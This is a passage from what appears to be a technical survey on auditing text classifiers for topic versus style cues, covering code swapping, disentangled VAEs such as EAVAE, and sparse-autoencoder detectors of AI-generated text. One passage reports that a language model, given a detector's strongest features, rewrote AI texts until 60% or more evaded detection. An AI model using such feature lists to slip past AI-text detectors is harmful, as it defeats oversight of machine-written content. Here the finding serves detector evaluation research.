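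interaction = 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.2.

The Shapley values already include this 0.2, assigning half to each code. Topic alone contributes 0.4 and style alone 0.1. Reporting the interaction separately shows that half of style's credit comes from its combination with this particular topic.

An interaction can also result from measuring scores as probabilities. Under the rule 2*t* + *s*, suppose *t* and *s* are both 1 in the original text and 0 in the reference text. The four logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the interaction is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.95, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, so the interaction is −0.16. Topic and style don't interact in the rule, and the negative value arises because probabilities level off near 1. Logits are therefore better when the classifier provides them.

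A large Shapley value for topic doesn't make a decision topic-driven. If the four scores were 0.9, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.2, the Shapley values would be 0.365 for topic and 0.335 for style, but swapping either one alone wouldn't flip the label. An auditor therefore needs the labels after each swap as well as the Shapley values.

### Agreement on rebuilt texts

All four scores come from decoded texts, so they explain the original decision only if the classifier gives similar outputs for the decoded text and the original. Before swapping any codes, the auditor should encode each text, decode it from its own codes, and compare the classifier's outputs for the two versions.

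The share of matching labels can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose the classifier answers "Doyle" for 90% of the originals and 90% of the rebuilt texts. The two answers would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of texts even if they were unrelated, so 85% agreement would be barely better than chance. The auditor should also measure agreement separately for each label. The auditor should compare the classifier's scores for the original and rebuilt texts as well, since a score can move close to the decision boundary without crossing it.

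If the auditor simply discards the texts whose label changes, the audit could be biased. If the decoder corrects spelling and simplifies punctuation, the labels most likely to change are those that depended on these features. The remaining decisions would then make the classifier look more topic-driven than it is. The auditor should report the discarded texts as unexplained.

Agreement can also be part of the training objective. *GenFacts* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers of time series such as sensor readings, trains its VAE to make the classifier's predictions match on original and rebuilt data. For text, this could help the decoder preserve small stylistic cues that affect the label. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because the decoder could also learn to produce the right label with the wrong cue, for instance by adding a detective to a story that the classifier had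 labelled by its punctuation.

### Swapped texts unlike any real text

Swapping can produce a text that nobody would write, such as a contract in the style of a chat between friends. The classifier may have learned nothing about such texts, so its output may not reflect how it usually decides. This problem is more likely if the codes are poorly separated. *LeapFactual* (2025), which deals with images, notes that when a code mixes information about the class with other information, altered examples can end up far from the original.

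DISSECT's evaluation includes a check that would also work for text. After training the generator, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a new classifier to distinguish generated images from real ones. On pictures of simple shapes, its accuracy was 49% for DISSECT's images, no better than guessing, and 95% to 100% for images from several modified VAEs. The high scores for the VAEs show that the classifier could detect unrealistic images. The generator's own discriminator could give misleading results, because the generator learned to fool it.

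For code swapping, the auditor should run this check on both the swapped texts and the texts rebuilt with their own codes. If the new classifier identifies 70% of each set as artificial, the decoder is the likely cause. If it identifies 70% of the rebuilt texts but 95% of the swapped ones, swapping has made the texts less realistic. The auditor can then restrict the swaps to reference texts whose topic and style codes resemble combinations found in real texts.

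### Leakage and the division of credit

Leakage can change which swaps flip the label, and it can also attribute one code's contribution to the other. If replacing the style code also weakens the original topic, the score when only the topic code is kept might fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The Shapley value for topic would then fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and the value for style would rise from 0.2 to 0.3.

Probes on the codes can detect leakage, but they don't show how much credit it shifts from one code to the other. To measure this, the auditor can run the whole procedure on simple classifiers with known rules. One could count words about detection, and another could measure average sentence length. Replacing the style code shouldn't change the word counter's output, and replacing the topic code shouldn't change the sentence-length classifier's output. Any credit the procedure gives to the wrong code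 is an error, whether the codes or the decoder caused it.

Suppose the procedure gives topic 90% of the credit for the word counter's scores and style 10%. If it then gives style 12% of the credit for the audited classifier's scores, this is little evidence that the classifier uses style. Each simple rule tests only one cue, so a procedure that handles sentence length correctly may still fail on punctuation. The auditor should therefore use several rules, including one for each cue the audit is meant to detect.

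## What is gained by building a classifier on separate codes?

A developer can build a new classifier that takes codes as input instead of text. An auditor can then swap one code and recompute the label without decoding anything back into text. The developer can also withhold a code. If the classifier receives only a style code, and that code contains no topic information, none of its decisions can be topic-driven.

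Most developers of such classifiers have the more practical goal of keeping accuracy high when the topics change. As with style embeddings, achieving this doesn't prove that the codes are free of topic information.

### Removing topic from a single code

An early design kept one code and tried to remove topic from it. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) did this for a classifier that guesses a writer's native language from their English. They first trained a plain classifier on Reddit posts from forums about Europe. The words most strongly associated with Swedish speakers in these posts included "Sweden", "Stockholm" and "Malmo". With ten languages to choose from, the classifier was right 52.5% of the time on new posts from the same forums, but only 25.7% on posts from unrelated forums.

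The posts had no topic labels, so Kumar and colleagues estimated topic from the words. They scored how strongly each word is associated with each native language, then combined the scores of a post's words into a distribution over the ten languages. An adversary learned to predict this distribution from the code, while the encoder learned to make the adversary's prediction uniform. A single adversary didn't work because the encoder stored the same information in another form, so the researchers kept all the adversaries they had trained and picked one at random at each step.

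They also tested the method on essays from TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, in which each essay answers one of eight prompts.

| Test texts | Plain classifier | Topic demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, familiar prompts | 62.0% | 61.9% |
| Essays, new prompt | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| Reddit, forums about Europe | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| Reddit, other forums | 25.7% | 22.9% |

Demoting topic helped slightly with new essay prompts, but on Reddit it lowered accuracy even in the unrelated forums, where it should have helped most. Kumar and colleagues stress that their method did better in those forums than other ways of removing topic, the best of which scored 21.9%. But all of these methods, including theirs, did worse than the plain classifier.

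The new classifier relied less on place names. Masking the 20 words most associated with each language lowered its score by 10.1 points on the European forums, compared with 19.7 for the plain classifier. However, "Greece", "Romania" and "France" were still among its most influential words by one of two measures.

The loss of accuracy may come from how topic was estimated. The topic distribution is a guess at the writer's native language, based on single words. A preposition that Polish speakers overuse raises the score for Polish just as "Warsaw" does, so the adversary can also penalise the encoder for storing style.

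### Rumours about new events

*Learning Disentangled Latent Topics for Twitter Rumour Veracity Classification* (Dougrez-Lewis, Liakata and colleagues, 2021) describes SAVED, a model that reads a rumour and its replies and judges whether the rumour is true, false or unverified. One of its two codes holds whatever predicts the replies' stance, such as support or denial, and the other holds the rest. An adversarial loss keeps stance out of the second code, and another loss reduces the mutual information between the two. *A Disentangled Adversarial Neural Topic Model for Separating Opinions from Plots* (2020), which describes a similar model for reviews, had already suggested rumours as an application.

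The hope was that the manner of a conversation would carry over to new events better than its facts. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues trained the model on rumours about four news events, tested it on a fifth, and repeated this for each event. They report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The F1 score for a label is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of texts given the label that should have it, and *R* is the share of texts that should have the label that are given it.

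| Input to the rumour classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| VAE with one code | 0.339 |
| VAE with two codes, no stance labels | 0.362 |
| SAVED, stance code only | 0.434 |
| SAVED, other code only | 0.375 |
| SAVED, both codes | 0.395 |

The classifier did better with the stance code alone than with both codes together. But splitting the code added only 0.023, while training with stance labels added another 0.072. Stance is also neither topic nor style as defined here, because a reply that denies a rumour makes a claim about it.

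SAVED had the highest accuracy in the paper's comparison (52.8%), but 51% of the rumours were true, so always answering "true" would have done almost as well. *VRoC* (2021), which also uses a VAE, had slightly lower accuracy (52.1%) but a higher macro-F1 (0.484), because it was much better at recognising false rumours.

### Hate speech on new platforms

Hate speech has different targets on different platforms, so a classifier trained on the data in *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023) could learn to associate hate with the groups that one platform's users attack most. The paper's model, CATCH, therefore stores the target, such as a religion or nationality, in one code and the other information in a second. It uses only the second code to predict whether a post is hateful.

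Sheth and colleagues trained CATCH on one of four platforms at a time and tested it on all four. The averages below compare CATCH with two other models. HateBERT is a version of BERT trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, and PEACE relies on sentiment and aggression.

| Model | Macro-F1, same platform | Macro-F1, other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| PEACE | 0.79 | 0.62 |
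| CATCH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

CATCH scored best in 11 of the 12 transfers to another platform but worse than HateBERT on every platform it was trained on. We would expect this pattern if CATCH had stopped using cues that work on only one platform. In the same study, GPT-4 averaged 0.65 across the four platforms with a few examples in its prompt, so even in 2023 a general language model came close to CATCH without separate codes.

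The loss trains the first code to predict the target but doesn't penalise the second for revealing it. As evidence of separation, Sheth and colleagues show two-dimensional plots in which the second codes of posts from different platforms overlap. Codes can overlap in such a plot and still reveal the target, so a leakage probe would have been a better test. Sheth and colleagues also list the need for target labels as a limitation. *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement* (2024) describes a successor, HATE-WATCH, that doesn't need them.

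### How EAVAE learns its codes

EAVAE, which Man and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, comes closer to separating topic from style as defined here. Its training has two stages. In the first, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learns to recognise authors from 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million people, including reviews, news articles and Reddit posts. For a document *i* and another document *j* by the same author, the loss is

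−log [exp(r_i · r_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(r_i · r_k / τ)],

where r_i is the document's embedding, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over the documents in the comparison. The constant τ, here 0.02, determines how much small differences matter. Suppose a document has a similarity of 0.8 with another by its author and 0.7 with one by a stranger. The fraction is e⁴⁰/(e⁴⁰ + e³⁵) = 0.993, and the loss is only 0.007. If the two similarities were the other way round, the loss would be 5.0. To make the task harder, the strangers' documents include some that share many words with the first.

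The second stage uses the resulting model as the style encoder and an existing text-embedding model as the topic encoder. The language model that rebuilds documents from the two codes, called the generator, also serves as the discriminator, which classifies pairs of style codes or pairs of topic codes as matching or not. It must also generate a written explanation for each decision.

This stage uses 132,000 "hard pairs" of documents, either by one author on different topics or by different authors on similar topics. Another language model, QwQ-32B, wrote the explanations that the generator learns to imitate.

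The encoders and the generator minimise the same loss, although Man and colleagues call this training adversarial. Unlike John and colleagues' model, EAVAE has no adversary trained against the encoders, so nothing directly penalises topic information in the style code. The KL terms discourage the encoders from storing the same information twice, but their weight is only 0.1.

### A shortcut in the hard pairs

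The hard pairs are meant to make topic useless for recognising authors. But if the training set contains only these two kinds of pair, texts on different topics always have the same author, and texts on similar topics always have different authors. The discriminator could then judge authorship correctly from topic alone, which would reward the style encoder for keeping topic information.

Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*. Their system first retrieves the 100 documents most likely to be by the same author as a given text, then a second model compares each one with the text and reorders the list. They trained the second model on pairs of documents by the same author on dissimilar topics. When all the counterexamples resembled the given text, the model learned to rank documents on other topics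 higher. The share of texts with a correct match in the top eight fell from 42.1% without reordering to 34.8%. With more varied counterexamples, it rose to 48.3%.

EAVAE ranks documents by the similarity of their style codes, not by the discriminator's answers, so it would not necessarily make the discriminator's errors. But the style codes could still contain topic information that helped the discriminator.

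### Finding the right author

Man and colleagues tested EAVAE on authorship attribution, in which a system ranks candidates by how likely they are to have written a text. They report two measures, both multiplied by 100. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank for the correct author, and Recall@8 is the share of texts whose correct author ranks in the top eight. If the correct author ranks first for one text, second for another and tenth for a third, MRR is 100 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 53.3, and Recall@8 is 66.7.

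The tests used Amazon reviews, fan fiction (PAN21) and HRS, a collection of texts in five genres from the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The comparison included LUAR and a 2024 method by Man and Nguyen.

| Model | Amazon, MRR | PAN21, MRR | HRS, MRR | HRS, Recall@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 93.4 | 60.1 | 29.2 | 41.8 |
| Man and Nguyen's method | 93.0 | 47.3 | 36.6 | 44.8 |
| EAVAE, first stage only | 94.0 | 57.9 | 41.2 | 52.7 |
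| EAVAE | 97.0 | 61.0 | 47.3 | 72.2 |

EAVAE has the highest MRR in all three tests, although its lead over LUAR on fan fiction is less than a point, and the two have the same Recall@8 there (66.2). On Amazon reviews there was little room to improve. The training data also included 3.5 million Amazon reviews, and the paper doesn't report whether any of those reviewers also appear in the test.

Only part of EAVAE's lead over LUAR on HRS comes from separate codes. LUAR is a much smaller model, with about 0.1 billion parameters, and EAVAE's first stage alone beats it by 12 points. The second stage adds 6.1 points of MRR (the difference between the last two rows), but on one of the five parts of HRS it lowers MRR from 33.2 to 32.2.

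It is unclear how much topic could help in the HRS test, because Man and colleagues don't specify whether they required the matching document to come from the same genre as the query or from a different one. Researchers can do either, as Fincke and Boschee (2024) explain in *Separating Style from Substance*. Agarwal and colleagues always required a different genre, and LUAR found a correct match in the top eight for 7.2% of their long texts, compared with the 41.8% in the table. The two tests therefore probably differ greatly in difficulty, and EAVAE's scores can't be compared with Agarwal and colleagues'.

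### Detecting AI-generated text

Man and colleagues also used the style codes to detect AI-generated text, without training them for this purpose. The detector compares a document's style code with those of *k* known samples from a language model and flags the document if the codes are similar enough. They tested it on data from M4, a collection of human and machine texts from several domains.

The measure, pAUC@*k*, covers only settings at which the detector falsely flags less than 1% of human texts. It is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate in this range, usually rescaled so that guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. With one sample, EAVAE averages 65.7, which means that it catches about 32% of machine texts on average over this range. With ten samples, it scores 98.5, which means that it catches about 97%.

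The published averages don't match the columns beside them. These are the scores for detecting a single language model from one sample:

| Model | Published average | Average of the four published domains | Fifth domain needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 63.2 | 57.9 | 84 |
| Man and Nguyen's method | 64.4 | 59.9 | 83 |
| EAVAE, first stage only | 65.2 | 60.4 | 85 |
| EAVAE | 65.7 | 63.4 | 75 |

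An omitted fifth domain is a likely explanation, because the same calculation with five or ten samples gives a missing score of about 100 for every model. If so, EAVAE was the worst of the four models in that domain with one sample, although its lead in the four published domains is larger than the averages suggest.

In the harder setting, where the detector has samples from several language models, EAVAE's average with ten samples is 97.7 in the paper's text but 94.7 in its table. The text must be wrong, because the four published scores average 93.3 and a perfect fifth score would raise that only to 94.7.

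The second stage didn't help everywhere. With five samples, it lowered the score on arXiv scientific papers from 88.7 to 85.4, while Man and Nguyen's method scored 96.1.

### How much does the split contribute?

Man and colleagues removed or replaced the parts of EAVAE one at a time and repeated the HRS test to measure what each part adds.

| Version | MRR | Recall@8 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 41.2 | 52.7 |
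| One code instead of two | 44.5 | 58.3 |
| Two codes, no discriminator | 45.4 | 66.0 |
| Two codes, discriminator without explanations | 45.5 | 65.4 |
| Two codes, learned prompts only | 43.3 | 66.1 |
| Full system | 47.3 | 72.2 |

They conclude that separate encoders are the most critical component. This is true for Recall@8, which falls by 13.9 points with a single code, more than with any other change to the second stage. But replacing the written prompts with learned ones lowers MRR by 4.0 points, while using a single code lowers it by only 2.8. The second stage raises MRR by 6.1 points in total, of which 3.3 come with a single-code VAE and the other 2.8, a little under half, come with splitting the code.

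The two measures differ because the split mainly helps get the right author onto a shortlist. It puts the right author in the top eight for an extra 13.9% of texts. If that author had previously ranked far down, and nothing else changed, the average reciprocal rank for those texts would now be 2.8/13.9 = 0.2, equivalent to fifth place.

Even these figures may overstate the effect of the split. Man and colleagues describe the single-code version as a standard VAE, which suggests that it also lacks the discriminator. If so, it should be compared with the two-code version without a discriminator, and the split then adds only 0.9 points of MRR and 7.7 points of Recall@8.

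The discriminator helps only if it writes explanations. Without them, the scores are almost the same as with no discriminator. The explanations came from QwQ-32B, a model about 20 times the size of EAVAE's generator, so part of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model's analysis rather than from better separation. The paper gives no measure of variation between training runs, which makes differences of a point or less hard to interpret.

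### What the explanations explain

Man and colleagues present the explanations as evidence that EAVAE is interpretable, but concede that their quality depends on the underlying language model and that they may not match human intuition. A more basic problem is that EAVAE doesn't use them to attribute texts. It ranks candidates by the similarity of their style codes. The explanations come from the generator, which makes a separate judgement about a pair of texts. Even for that judgement, the generator gives its verdict before the explanation, because the prompt specifies that order.

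QwQ-32B also received the correct label with each pair, so the training explanations justify known answers. The generator can learn to write a plausible justification without identifying the cue that determined its verdict. To test this, an auditor could remove the cited feature from both documents and check whether the verdict changes. The paper doesn't include this test.

The one explanation the paper prints also raises doubts about the style codes. It compares two recipe reviews by the same person, one of a chicken dish and one of pink lemonade cupcakes. Some of the evidence it cites is convincingly about style, such as the phrase "make this again" and a closing note that begins "Made for". But it also mentions chicken, beans and lemon juice. According to the published prompt, the generator receives only the two style codes, not the reviews. If it wrote the explanation from that prompt,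 the ingredients must have come from the style codes, which would mean topic information had leaked into them. If it had other information, the explanation isn't evidence of what the codes contain.

A leakage probe could help settle this, but Man and colleagues don't report one, and better retrieval can't replace it. HRS would be a convenient source of test texts because its Stack Exchange posts about literature and science share a format but differ in subject. Whether style and content can be disentangled at all remains an open question in authorship research, according to *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025).

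### Similar gains without separate codes

Agarwal and colleagues' system, SADIRI-V2, has no topic code. It discourages reliance on topic only by training on the two least similar documents by each of 197,559 authors. An earlier 0.3-billion-parameter system with the same strategy found a correct match in the top eight for 26.0% of the long HRS texts. Replacing its language model with a 12-billion-parameter one raised this to 42.1%, before any reordering. For a developer who only wants accuracy on new topics, a larger model and well-chosen pairs may be enough.

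An auditor needs the codes to be separate and the style code to contain the right kind of style. Models like EAVAE learn to give all of an author's texts similar style codes, although many people write in several styles. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modelled each of 40,000 authors as a mixture of one to seven clusters of style embeddings. A single cluster worked best for only 21% of authors, two to four for 61%, and five or more for 18%. Some clusters may reflect topic, since Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no perfect way" to remove it from the embeddings. But the clusters also improved attribution with embeddings designed to ignore topic.

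Training on pairs of texts by the same author tends to leave formality out of the style code if authors vary how formally they write. An auditor who suspects that a filter reacts to formality would instead need to train on pairs of equally formal texts.

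## Do sparse autoencoders separate the cues better?

To train a style code on pairs of texts, the auditor must decide in advance what counts as style. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the auditor can decide later. The SAE splits a model's internal activations into thousands of features without using labels, and people or language models name the features afterwards. Training does not sort the features into topic and style, so someone has to do that from the names.

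### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A single activation usually responds to several unrelated properties of the text, so it is hard to interpret on its own.

An SAE turns the activations *x* of one token into a much longer list of features *h*, then rebuilds the activations from it:

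h = max(0, W_e x + b_e),

x̂ = W_d h + b_d.

Training sets the tables W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt activations. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i h_i.

The first part of the training loss penalises errors in rebuilding *x*. The second part, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so most features stay at zero for any given token.

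Suppose the activations have strength *a* along one feature's unit-length direction, and no other feature matters. The loss is then (a − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the SAE would store a strength of 3 as 2.5 and a strength of 0.4 as zero. The sparsity penalty can therefore remove weak signals, including faint stylistic ones. Some SAEs have no such penalty and instead keep only the *k* largest features for each token.

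The two codes in EAVAE are dense, meaning most of their numbers are nonzero for every text, and Man and colleagues assigned one code to style and the other to content before training. An SAE has no such assignment, but it might still favour topic. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, show that under certain assumptions, training an SAE is equivalent to fitting a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of themes. They conclude that SAE features are "thematic components". However, their mathematics defines a "theme" as any direction that recurs across documents, so it could also be a writing habit. Their method for attaching words to features also discounts common words, so it would probably miss a feature based on "of" or "the".

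### A detector made of named features

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built detectors of AI-generated text in which every cue has a written description. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and took activations from its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. They did this at four layers (7, 13, 17 and 22), with 16,384 SAE features for each. They compared three kinds of SAE:

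- Base SAEs are existing public SAEs for the unmodified Gemma.
- Adapted SAEs are the same SAEs after further training on the unmodified model's activations for texts from the detection data.
- Detector SAEs come from a Gemma that the researchers had first fine-tuned to detect AI text. Only these can help explain an existing classifier.

For each document, the method records every feature's strongest activation on any token. For each feature, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reads ten sample documents and writes a short description of what the feature responds to. It then uses the description to estimate how strongly the feature responds in 50 documents. The description's score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true activations.

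Dugan and colleagues kept only features that scored above 0.7 and used them in a logistic regression,

logit = b + Σ_i w_i h_i,

whose training pushes most of the weights w_i to exactly zero. On average, between about 40 and 110 features contribute to a decision about a general text, depending on the kind of SAE.

They trained the detectors on 610,000 English texts from the COLING collection, written by people and 41 language models. The table gives the AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used earlier, as a percentage. The last column gives the share of AI texts caught when the detector falsely flags 5% of human texts. Gram2vec counts stylistic features such as punctuation and function words. Binoculars and ReMoDetect are existing detectors that were not trained on these data.

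| Detector | AUC, familiar data | AUC, COLING test | AUC, RAID test | Caught, COLING test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram2vec | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 33.6% |
| Binoculars | 75.8 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 59.9% |
| ReMoDetect | 76.5 | 91.6 | 73.2 | 75.0% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 53.2% |
| Base SAEs | 95.2 | 88.2 | 93.0 | 61.3% |
| Adapted SAEs | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 89.2% |
| Detector SAEs | 99.2 | 82.4 | 92.0 | 49.1% |

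The detector SAEs almost match the fine-tuned Gemma on familiar data and share its weakness on the COLING test. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two make the same decisions, so an auditor would also have to compare their labels text by text. The adapted SAEs do best on both unfamiliar test sets. However, scientific papers, Wikipedia and question answering appear in both training and testing, so a detector that relied on such subjects could still do well.

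### Are the deciding features topical or stylistic?

For reviews of scientific papers, the features that determine the label are almost all stylistic. These are some of the strongest features in the detector SAEs, which Dugan and colleagues trained separately for reviews by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. A feature's effect is its average contribution to the logit, and a positive effect favours the label "AI".

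| Feature | Effect | Human reviews with it | AI reviews with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail (GPT-4o) | +1.00 | 1,400 | 79,922 |
| Double colons after bold headings (GPT-4o) | +0.67 | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" (Llama) | +0.99 | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | −0.92 | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "See", pointing to another passage | −0.84 | 42,744 | 755 |
| "Seem" or "seems" | −0.81 | 59,993 | 1,133 |

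The data make this result more likely. They pair human reviews with AI ones, so both sets should cover mostly the same papers, and a paper's topic can't be used to tell whether a human or an AI reviewed it. The task is also very easy, since even gram2vec reached an AUC of 100.

Topic matters more in the general texts. Seven of the 15 base SAE features that most favour "AI" concern code or software, such as HTML attributes and licence notices. Another responds to celebrity news. Dugan and colleagues suggest that detectors built on the unmodified model may rely more on such shortcuts. The detector SAEs mix both kinds of cue. For example, frequent use of "the" counts towards AI, while football and tennis commentary counts towards a human author.

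To test the descriptions, Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite texts to remove one feature at a time. They compared the resulting change in the logit with the change from setting that feature to zero. Across features, the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.81 for reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for general texts. The rewrites also affected features they weren't meant to change. For the detector SAEs on general texts, they moved the targeted feature by 63% of its typical strength and the other active features by 27% on average.

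In another test, Gemini received a list of the strongest features and rewrote AI texts to make them pass as human. After up to three rounds, at least 60% of the detected AI texts passed in five of the six combinations of SAE and dataset, and 22% passed in the sixth. The paper's main text gives a range of 60% to 100% for all six, but the exception appears in its appendix. Simply asking Gemini to make the text sound human worked at most 8.7% of the time. If the rewrites preserved the topic, the flipped decisions meet half the definition of a style-driven decision.

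### Searching a news classifier for cues

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, an interactive tool that ranks features by how they relate to a classifier's predictions and errors, since an auditor can't read thousands of features one by one. The paper demonstrates the tool on a BERT model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The SAE turns each token's 768 activations into 6,144 features, of which eight are active at a time.

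In SAEfarer, the user chooses a predicted label and a true label. For each feature, the tool calculates what share of the articles that activate it have that combination. If 200 articles activate a feature and the model mislabels 30 of them as Business when they belong in Sci/Tech, the feature scores 15% for that error. The features with the highest scores are the most likely to help explain the error.

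One feature in the news model responds to sports statistics. The model gives an article a high probability of being about sports whether this feature is weakly or strongly active. This is a topical cue, the kind we want for this task. But Kerrigan and colleagues caution that the rankings show only correlation, so to find out whether the model uses the statistics, an auditor would still have to remove them or set the feature to zero.

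Five doctoral students tried the tool and generally found the rankings helpful, although some doubted the SAE's quality because not all its features had a clear meaning. Most also wanted to see every feature active in a given text, which an auditor would need in order to explain a single decision.

### When selected features mislead

An SAE has thousands of features, so it is easy to find some that seem to separate two groups. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show how this can mislead. They took 1,000 worked solutions that had earned a language model a high reward during training and 1,000 that had earned a low one. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts and tested whether its features separated good reasoning from bad.

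They measured separation with the silhouette score. For one text, it is

(b − a)/max(a, b),

where *a* is its average distance to the other texts in its own group and *b* is its average distance to those in the other group. If a = 2 and b = 4, the score is 0.5. The average over all texts is close to 1 for compact, distant groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005, so the groups overlapped almost completely. Nagilla and colleagues then kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP. The score rose to 0.79. But they measured this separation on the same texts they had used to choose the features. When they repeated the procedure with a general-purpose SAE, none of its features passed the selection threshold.

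They also checked whether simpler cues could explain the difference. A classifier that counts words and short phrases had an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. A classifier using only three structural features (the solution's length, whether its reasoning section is closed, and whether it boxes a final answer) reached 0.70. A boxed answer appears in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, so this cue alone gives an AUC of ½ + 0.30/2 = 0.65.

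Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete, not how good its reasoning is. The evidence for a confound is convincing, but it is less clear that completeness is the main one. The 0.70 figure has an uncertainty of ±0.20, and removing the answer formatting barely affected the word-counting classifier. The remaining difference in vocabulary could come from the kind of problem, which would make it a difference in topic. An auditor who finds a group of "style" features should run the same comparison with simple word counts and length before trusting that label.

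### Who assigns the features, and how reliably?

With an SAE, whoever reads the feature descriptions decides which features count as topic and which as style, and can revise that choice without retraining anything. A detector like Dugan and colleagues' also adds up the features' contributions, so an auditor can remove all the topical features from the sum and recompute the label, as in a classifier built on separate codes.

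However, the result can depend on whether a single ambiguous feature counts as topical or stylistic. Suppose the topical features contribute 0.8 to the logit, the stylistic ones 0.3 and the ambiguous one 0.6, and the constant *b* is −0.7, so the logit is 1.0. If the ambiguous feature is topical, removing topic gives −0.4 and removing style gives 0.7, so the decision is topic-driven. If it is stylistic, removing topic gives 0.2 and removing style gives 0.1, so neither flips the label.

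Features that mix topic and style are common. A bracket in a piece of code is punctuation, but it also reveals that the text is about programming. One of the detector SAEs' strongest features for human authorship is described as combining personal narratives, bracketed punctuation and conversational phrases. It has a high score of 0.88, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a feature captures a single cue.

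Descriptions can also be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" appears nowhere else in the sample texts, the description will probably mention only "Tom" and still get a perfect score. In an informal check of some of their features, Dugan and colleagues found that about half had essentially perfect descriptions and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

A feature's meaning can also change with how strongly it activates. In the news model, one feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to the verb "shuttled" and to an aircraft carrier called *Enterprise*. A description based only on the strongest examples would miss the weaker responses. One cue can also be spread across several features. Three of the strongest features in the GPT-4o detector respond to "potential" or "potentially", so setting one of them to zero would leave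 much of the cue in place.

### Do the same features appear in every training run?

If a feature appears in only one training run, an explanation based on it partly reflects chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large SAEs on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values between runs. The SAEs shared 30% of their features.

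The share of stable features varies widely with sparsity. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70m, a very small language model. They counted a feature as stable if the other two SAEs at the same level each had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256.

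Six statistics from a single run predicted which features were stable, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to those of its neighbours in the same SAE. Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. An auditor could use such a predictor to flag doubtful features without training several SAEs.

Stylistic features may be the least stable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs with those that did so in at most 5%. The unstable features more often responded to surface details such as capital letters, punctuation and parts of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in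 4% and 32%, respectively.

These unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, but a classifier could still give them large weights. In the Llama review detector, one of the strongest signs of a human author is a closing bracket followed by a full stop. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, as a group, span much the same region of activation space in every run. Each run seems to divide that region along different axes, as in the earlier example of rotated codes. The total contribution of the punctuation features may therefore be more reproducible than the contribution of any one of them.

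VAEs have a similar problem. In the experiments by Locatello and colleagues, the random seed often mattered more than the settings.

### Cues nobody expected

An SAE's main advantage is that it can reveal a cue nobody thought to look for. Few auditors would have listed double colons after bold headings as a sign of GPT-4o. A model with two dense codes would put this cue in one code or the other, depending on the training pairs, with no label of its own.

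But an SAE can also miss cues. The SAEs for the fine-tuned detector didn't explain 3% to 5% of the variation in its activations on general texts, and the adapted SAEs for the unmodified Gemma didn't explain 11% to 15%. The filter for good descriptions then removed more than 40% of the positively scored features from the detector's SAEs. The removed features can't affect the new classifier, but they could still influence the detector it is meant to explain.

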